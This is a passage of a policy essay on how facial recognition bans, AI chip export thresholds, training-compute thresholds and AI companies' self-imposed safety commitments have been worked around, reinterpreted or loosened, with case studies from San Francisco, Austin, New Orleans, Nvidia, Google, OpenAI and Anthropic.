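The amendment may have opened a gap. It limited the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and added the same words to the ban on information obtained from it. The words were probably meant to exempt employees' own phones. Read literally, though, the ban on information might no longer cover a search that another town's police run on their own software. The grammar also allows a reading in which the ban still covers a result that an officer receives on a city computer.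 San Francisco's police have not relied on the gap, and in January 2021 they told all their officers that the ban covered information from "city or non-city entities".

The amendment also weakened enforcement. People can sue only if the city fails to correct a violation within 30 days of being notified, and a single search by an officer usually ends long before anyone outside the department learns of it.

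San Francisco voters loosened the city's wider surveillance rules in March 2024. Under the current Administrative Code, police may use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. The face recognition ban survived because it applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

### Searches by neighbouring police

MacMillan (2024), a reporter for The Washington Post, found that officers in San Francisco and Austin repeatedly asked other agencies to run searches for them. He obtained Austin police emails through public records requests and from anonymous sources. The watchdog group Secure Justice gave him a report that San Francisco's police had sent to the city's supervisors.

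In that report, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) listed four requests that two officers made in 2020 and 2021. Three went to a fusion center, an office where state and local forces share intelligence, and one to the police in neighbouring Daly City. One request included photographs from two crimes, which probably explains why MacMillan counted five searches. None produced a match. Two of the searches were for a stabbing case, in which a San Francisco officer later recognised the suspect after the department had circulated three alerts.

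The department held its first training on the ban in September 2020, fourteen months after the ban took effect, so the officer who made the May 2020 requests may not have known the rule. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the June 2021 requests, which came five months after the department's bulletin.

A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. He would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. The city did not penalise the department. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted nine to none to pass *Annual Surveillance Report Regarding Surveillance Technology* (2023), a resolution that noted the requests and the promise of better training and accepted the report.

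Austin's council had also tried to prevent such requests. Its June 2020 resolution bars city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for an imminent danger. Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, a service with billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Austin officers emailed at least six explicit requests between May 2022 and January 2024, and Leander's police sent results in at least seven other cases without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name with each other as someone who could help.

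Some of the Austin searches seem to have found the right person. "That's him! Thank you very much," one officer replied. Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorised the searches, and that it had started a process to investigate them.

Neither police department defended the requests as lawful, so the wording of the ban was not the main weakness in either city. But such requests are hard to detect, since investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about its use either, because the authorities treat a match as a lead, not evidence.

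Matches that officers did not explicitly request are harder to judge. In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the regional fusion center replied with a name from its face-matching software. The center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the center runs such a search whenever it gets an identification request (*Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, 2021). An officer who knows this can get a search done without mentioning facial recognition. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, said he had seen evidence that San Francisco's police commonly did so. A police spokesman called this claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The exception for unsolicited matches depends on what the officer meant to ask for, which is hard to establish when the officer sent a bulletin asking only for a name.

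### New Orleans

The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, The Lens, a local news site, had revealed that the police were using it despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020).

The ban lasted about nineteen months. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition in violent crime investigations, according to Police Magazine (2022). It added safeguards in August, but dropped a requirement that a judge approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that judges had objected that they first needed to understand the technology better.

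Under the 2022 rules, detectives had to send a still image to a state fusion center in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police also had to report their searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". Investigators complained that the process was slow and often failed to identify anyone.

Meanwhile, police were getting possible matches faster from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. In 2022 or early 2023 it began running live facial recognition on about 200 of them, mainly in and around the French Quarter. The software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent the name and location of each possible match to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored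 New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement in May and called it the first known in a major American city.

Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its facial recognition had played a role in at least 34 arrests. The Post found that at least four people arrested with its help faced only nonviolent charges, although the 2022 rules allowed facial recognition only for violent crimes. The police did not include any of the cases in their reports to the council.

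The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had ordered the alerts to officers' phones to stop on 8 April, after a captain raised concerns and about two months after the Post began requesting records. She also opened a review of how officers had used the alerts.

Supporters of the arrangement argued that police had only received tips. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, said in the commission's *Face Value* that the ordinance let police use matches that they had not requested and that came from a system they did not control. "So, technically, no law was broken," he concluded. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana argued that the ordinance did not allow live facial recognition from an outside organisation.

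The comparison with a neighbour works for an unexpected phone call, but it is much weaker for officers who installed an app to receive alerts. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde pictures and asked for help finding him. Lagarde identified a suspect by his face, added him to the watch list after police obtained a warrant, and alerted them when a camera detected him. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video. Even so, the police started the search, so the match was hardly unsolicited.

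Using a private operator also avoided other safeguards. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, said Project NOLA did not have to share information about matches that could be critical evidence in court. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* adds that public records laws do not cover such operators. Lagarde replies that the people who host his cameras can unplug them if he abuses their trust, but this gives no control to the people walking past.

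The council considered Ordinance 35,137 (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025), which would have authorised the live system. One of its two sponsors withdrew it in August 2025, and his spokesperson said it needed further study (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own system instead. The ACLU said that idea had stalled over fears that state or federal agencies, which had increased immigration enforcement in the area, would take control of the system.

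In December 2025, NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) found that alerts to officers were still on hold. But Project NOLA was still running searches for state and federal police, and sending city police "unsolicited" tips about people it knew they were looking for. *New Orleans is pioneering live facial recognition surveillance* (Kaste, 2025) reported that the new mayor and the police chief disagreed about the technology. The network was still running when Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026) described it in August 2026. The pause had removed the app, but police could still receive much the same information by phone, text or email.

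### How far a city can extend its ban

Many cities left more room for outside help than San Francisco or Austin did. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get facial recognition information through others. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect databases or technology that "another government entity" operates. Ricky Burgess, a councilman who voted for the bill under protest, called it "window dressing" and said the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania.

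Police and campaigners can also read the same ban differently. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup that her department could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because the city's ban forbids police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. His reading is persuasive when an officer requests a search or follows up on one, but less so when an officer only opens an email.

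An explicit ban on receiving results, like San Francisco's, would have settled that argument. Such a ban also gives an honest police department a clear rule to teach its officers. But it is hard to enforce because officers may not know how a tipster identified someone. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts made this point to The Markup and favoured a federal restriction. A state law would also help. A Texas law, for example, could bind police in both Austin and Leander, whereas Austin's council has no authority over Leander's police.

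In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition by its police and also by private businesses in places open to the public, such as restaurants and shops. Businesses and agencies may still use it where they need it to comply with federal, state or local law, as border officers do at the airport. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance sought exemptions for banks, hotels, retailers and others, and the Oregon Bankers Association wanted banks to be able to give police evidence of robberies.

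The bankers' request shows why it matters that a ban covers businesses, since a shop's own system can give police names that they could not lawfully look up. A rule like Portland's might have prevented much of what happened in New Orleans, because Project NOLA depends on bars and shops to host its cameras. Such a rule would most clearly cover a camera that scans customers inside a bar, and less clearly one above the door that scans the street for a nonprofit elsewhere. Under the European Union's ban, the answer would instead have depended on whether Project NOLA was acting for the police.

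### Whether the bans cost solved crimes

Police argue that a ban makes them ignore useful leads. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," Sena told The Markup. Kirkpatrick made a similar case to the New Orleans council in June 2025, after ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that Project NOLA used facial recognition to track one of the escapees.

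That example is better evidence for the technology than for the alerts. The escape happened on 16 May, more than five weeks after Kirkpatrick ordered the alerts to stop, so police evidently benefited from the network without them.

The strongest figures supporting the police argument also come from New Orleans. Project NOLA claimed its 34 arrests in a little over two years, while the official process with its two examiners had led to only one since October 2022. But the two systems did different jobs. Project NOLA's alerts located people already on a watch list, whereas the fusion center tried to identify unknown faces. Nobody has verified the 34 arrests, and a police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes overstated his technology's role. Some of the suspects might have been caught without the alerts.

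The searches in Austin are better evidence that a ban can deprive police of leads, because emails show that officers recognised suspects in the results. Two of the men identified through searches, one in a knife assault and one in an armed robbery, were awaiting trial when MacMillan wrote, and the robbery suspect said he was innocent. San Francisco's five searches identified nobody, but that is too few to judge by.

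By May 2025, The Washington Post and others had reported at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that involved facial recognition. Project NOLA has not published a full list of its cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often its alerts have led police to pursue the wrong person.

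## AI chip export controls: products redesigned to fit a number

American export controls on AI chips depend on figures that manufacturers print on data sheets, unlike a city's ban on facial recognition, which depends on police conduct that outsiders can rarely see. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Officials can approve a sale, but according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), they reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse. Until 2026 the rule therefore worked as a near-ban on the chips it covered.

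The chip export controls are also the best-documented test of a numerical threshold in AI policy. The government published its thresholds, and Nvidia, the dominant manufacturer, published the specifications of the chips it designed in response, so anyone can compare the two. When the government changed the thresholds, Nvidia designed another chip.

### Two conditions in 2022

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that calculate quickly and constantly exchange results. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set a threshold for each ability. A chip needed an export licence if it both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

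A chip's processing performance score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different kinds of calculation on roughly the same scale. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The government evidently set both thresholds to catch the A100. Its successor, the H100, was far above them, with a score of about 15,800 and links of 900 gigabytes per second.

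The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to lower only one figure. About a month after the rule came out, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes these as near-identical chips with reduced bandwidth. Under the cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, a weapon had to meet all of several technical conditions to escape the ban.

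Slower links hinder training, but engineers can compensate by dividing a model so that the chips exchange less data, or by sending data while the chips are calculating. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the controls, argues that regulators set the bandwidth threshold without accounting for the models developers could train on chips below it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, then among the world's best, on 2,048 H800s.

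### Performance density

The government revised the test in October 2023 after learning that chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It renamed the score *total processing performance* (TPP) and dropped the bandwidth condition, so slowing a chip's links no longer took it out of the definition.

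A test of TPP alone would have had an obvious weakness, because a buyer could combine many small chips that each fell below the limit. The bureau therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The strictest tier covers data-centre chips with either of the following:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

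If Nvidia had cut the A100 design into two equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But each would have had half the area, so the density would have stayed at 6.04 and both would still have needed a licence. Nvidia would have had to cut the design into four to bring each chip below 1,600, and customers would then have had to connect four times as many chips.

A second tier covered weaker chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies could sell these to China after giving the bureau 25 days to object.

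The bureau exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, unless their TPP reached 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth of the cores switched off and a score of about 4,700. The exemption also relied on gaming cards being poor substitutes for data-centre chips, partly because Nvidia's software stopped them from exchanging data directly. *Whack-a-Chip* reports that the start-up Tiny Corp released modified software in 2024 that removed this limit on the RTX 4090.

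### What the H20 kept

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20, which *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes as specially designed to meet the export limits. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing capacity switched off. The table gives Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers and the scores calculated from them.

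| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 |

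The H20 scored 32 points below the limit of 2,400, and its density was below 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying the bureau. Once the bandwidth condition was gone, Nvidia also gave the H20 the fast links it had removed from the H800.

The new test left out memory bandwidth (last column), which is the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. The H20's is about a fifth higher than the H100's. Bandwidth matters most when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read through the whole model to produce each word or part of a word. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read it 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 may answer a single user faster despite being the weaker chip. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can then use each reading of the model for many calculations.

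Nvidia still gave up more performance with the H20 than with the H800. In training, where raw computing speed matters most, it would take almost seven H20s to match one H100. The bureau's stated concern in 2023 was mainly training, and by that standard its second definition worked. From late 2024, however, developers increasingly improved their models' answers by having them reason at length before replying. This made chips that run models well, such as the H20, more valuable than the drafters had assumed.

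The government recognized the importance of memory before it acted on the H20. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, but not memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore buy the memory as part of an H20, but not separately.

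### Political decisions to loosen the rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, according to the company's filing to investors. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. Three months later, Becher reports, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. This was a change of policy by the administration, not the result of a redesigned chip or a new reading of the rule.

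The US government relaxed the controls much further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips sold to China with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. This time the government had set the limit to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remained under the presumption of denial.

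The rule that added memory bandwidth to the published test also let more chips through. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

The new rule guards against redesign by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out, so a manufacturer cannot build a new one to fit just under the limits. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. For each chip, a company may send China no more than half the number it has sold to American users.

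These safeguards had little to do with how many chips reached China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that bureau head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was holding up the deliveries. It approved the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

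Nvidia then stopped selling the H200 in China. Its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November, days after Jensen Huang left the post. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who thinks China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's. The American licensing policy from January still allows the sales.

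### Smuggling and rented chips

Smuggling was another way for Chinese developers to get powerful chips. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The definition already covers the H100, so a better threshold would not stop people from smuggling it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats widespread smuggling as a sign that the 2023 definition succeeded, because buyers turned to smuggling once legal substitutes were gone. That argument overlooks the H20, which Nvidia sold legally for more than a year, but it fairly describes the market for training chips.

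The other route was to rent chips abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy H100s and let a Chinese company use them over the internet, since no chip entered China. As when Leander's police ran searches for officers in Austin, someone outside the ban did the work. The 2023 rule required a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, but not to data centres with non-Chinese owners and Chinese customers. The bureau said at the time that it was concerned about rented computing and was still considering a response.

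The response came into force on 19 November 2026 and set another numerical threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster on paper. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them.

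The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary considered the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. A chip's data sheet shows whether it is powerful enough to need a licence, but preventing diversion also requires knowing who uses the chip after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rest on the assumption that someone can detect diversion and verify the end user, but provide no means of doing either.

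### Training-compute thresholds

Governments have also used numbers to decide which AI models need special oversight. The usual measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26, and California adopted the same figure in a 2025 law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also used it to control exports of unpublished model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. None of these rules bans a model, but developers might try to stay under the thresholds to avoid them.

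Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform 10^25 operations in about a month. The 760 H100s allowed under the new rule on rented chips would need more than a year.

Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Developers had found that training models with more compute on more data improved them fairly predictably. They can also estimate compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters active in each calculation, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

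DeepSeek's V3 shows that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading public reasoning model, on mathematics and coding tests.

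*Distillation* weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on many answers written by a larger one, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model, and reported that the resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which should include writing such examples, but it does not mention the much larger amount used to train the model that wrote them.

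A separate problem is that thresholds on training compute don't count the computation used to run a model. A reasoning model can spend a few seconds or many minutes on a question, and it often does better with more time. Two companies could therefore get very different results from the same model, yet it would fall on the same side of the threshold for both.

These weaknesses matter less if the threshold is only a first filter. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. Regulators then have to make the judgements that the threshold was meant to avoid, but for far fewer models.

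Political decisions have weakened the American thresholds more than evasion has. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In May his administration announced that it would not enforce the rule on model weights, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

### How quickly the numbers changed

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that it is easy to check. An exporter can classify a chip from its specifications without knowing what the buyer intends, whereas chemical stocks are hard to judge because intent matters. If anyone doubts the data sheet, a laboratory can test a sample. Even so, companies found several ways to calculate the score under the 2022 formula, and the bureau had to rewrite its instructions.

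Defenders also argue that a government can update a number when a manufacturer designs around it. The bureau can do this quickly because it may issue rules without first seeking public comment, and its first controls on chips took effect two weeks after it announced them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) reported that further updates were likely at least once a year.

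The government has been slow to restrict redesigned chips and close gaps in its rules. Nvidia took about a month to offer the A800, and the government took a year to restrict it. The H20 was on sale for more than a year before a letter restricted it in April 2025, and the government abandoned that restriction after three months. The rule on rented chips came three years after the bureau had acknowledged the problem. In 2023 the bureau refused to postpone its rules by six months because, it said, Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile.

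A threshold also goes out of date even when nobody is trying to evade it. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled about every 17 months. A fixed limit will cover more and more ordinary products unless the government raises it. Each time it does, companies can lobby for a limit that allows the products they want to sell.

Even at its slowest, the bureau has changed its limits faster than most treaty members could change theirs. The 400-gram limit on explosive bullets has not changed since 1868, although armies stopped following it literally long ago. But the bureau can also loosen its limits quickly. The January 2026 rule for the H200 took effect on the day it was published, with no public comment period.

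## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

The US Commerce Department can loosen its chip limits in a day, but it has to publish the new rule, and Congress can question its officials. An AI company has even more freedom over the limits on its own products. It writes them, interprets them, judges whether it has complied, and can change them whenever its leaders agree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each dropped or loosened a prominent promise since January 2024. They mostly amended the text instead of reinterpreting it, probably because a company that can rewrite its own limits has little need to argue about what they mean.

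### Military work at Google and OpenAI

According to Bicheno (2025), Google published its AI principles in 2018, apparently in response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, an American defence project that used AI to identify military targets. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The phrase "principal purpose or implementation" resembles "primarily designed" in the 1996 rules on landmines. Google could still sell cloud storage or translation software to an army, since neither has injury as its main purpose, but it could not build a system for aiming weapons.

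On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole section. It had still been online on 30 January, according to Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the replacement promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google had replaced a rule with a standard that does not exclude any particular product.

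Google wrote in its blog post that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 and that democracies should lead in AI. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the second reason. These reasons explain why Google might want military work, but they do not show that the old limit was a mistake, since better AI also makes AI weapons more dangerous. Google mentioned an update in the post but did not specify what had changed, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*.

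OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI's usage policy had banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare". The new policy still required users not to harm others or "develop or use weapons". The old text would have plainly prohibited an army from using ChatGPT to plan supply routes, but under the new text OpenAI had to decide whether that use counted as harm.

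OpenAI's changelog described the edit as making the policy "clearer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. A spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. A ban on military use can indeed cover harmless work, much as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition covered city employees' phones. San Francisco exempted the phones and kept the ban, and OpenAI could have done the same for defensive cybersecurity. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it.

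### A safeguard narrowed eight days before it applied

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a more elaborate set of promises called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was a set of safeguards meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It included filters on the model's answers and security against theft of the model's weights.

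On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard required it to guard against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

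Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the filters, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. Anthropic underrated theft, because one thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy. The company could also have made this argument much earlier, since it did not depend on anything learned that spring.

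Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, which its policy allowed, without having established that the model needed it. It explained that it wanted to develop and test the protections before it needed them. The timing looks bad, but a company determined to avoid its own rule could have declared the model safe enough for the lower level.

### Pausing only if rivals are careful or far behind

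The 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, also committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay development in only two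 situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

In the first situation Anthropic has to make a strong safety case, and in the second it has to match its competitors' precautions. If a careless rival is three months behind, neither situation applies, so Anthropic may continue without a strong safety case. It would also be under the most commercial pressure to continue then.

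Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, since models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies remained inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to reach the highest levels of security, because defending against the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

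The last argument is serious, but the old policy had already allowed for it. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the general commitment before it needed the exception.

Anthropic considered defining the unwritten higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Outsiders would have found such a redefinition harder to notice than the open rewrite. The new policy added duties, including a report on risks every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports. Even so, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible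 Scaling Policy v3*.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its promises depend on competitors. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was scored "medium" or lower. The new version dropped that score and instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

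The clause resembles the reservations of governments that joined the Geneva Protocol but kept a right to retaliate with gas. A gas attack is fairly visible, but outsiders can see little of a rival's safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself whether they are comparable to its own. The clause's best protection is OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment, because this would at least let others dispute its judgement.

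### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets a threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for Anthropic to observe or expect as much AI progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, with automation a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speedup. Anthropic revised this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons before it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

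That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version whose figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had since crossed it.

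A factor of 1.97 is proportionally about as close to its limit as Nvidia's H20 was to the American chip threshold. But anyone could check the H20 against a data sheet, while Anthropic's number depends on disputed estimates and confidential records. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other developers speed up.

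In an amended prospectus for investors on 10 November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. Under the 2025 policy, a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to provide security against theft by states, or to pause if it could not. Under the 2026 policy, it plans to log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models for dangerous goals and publish the findings.

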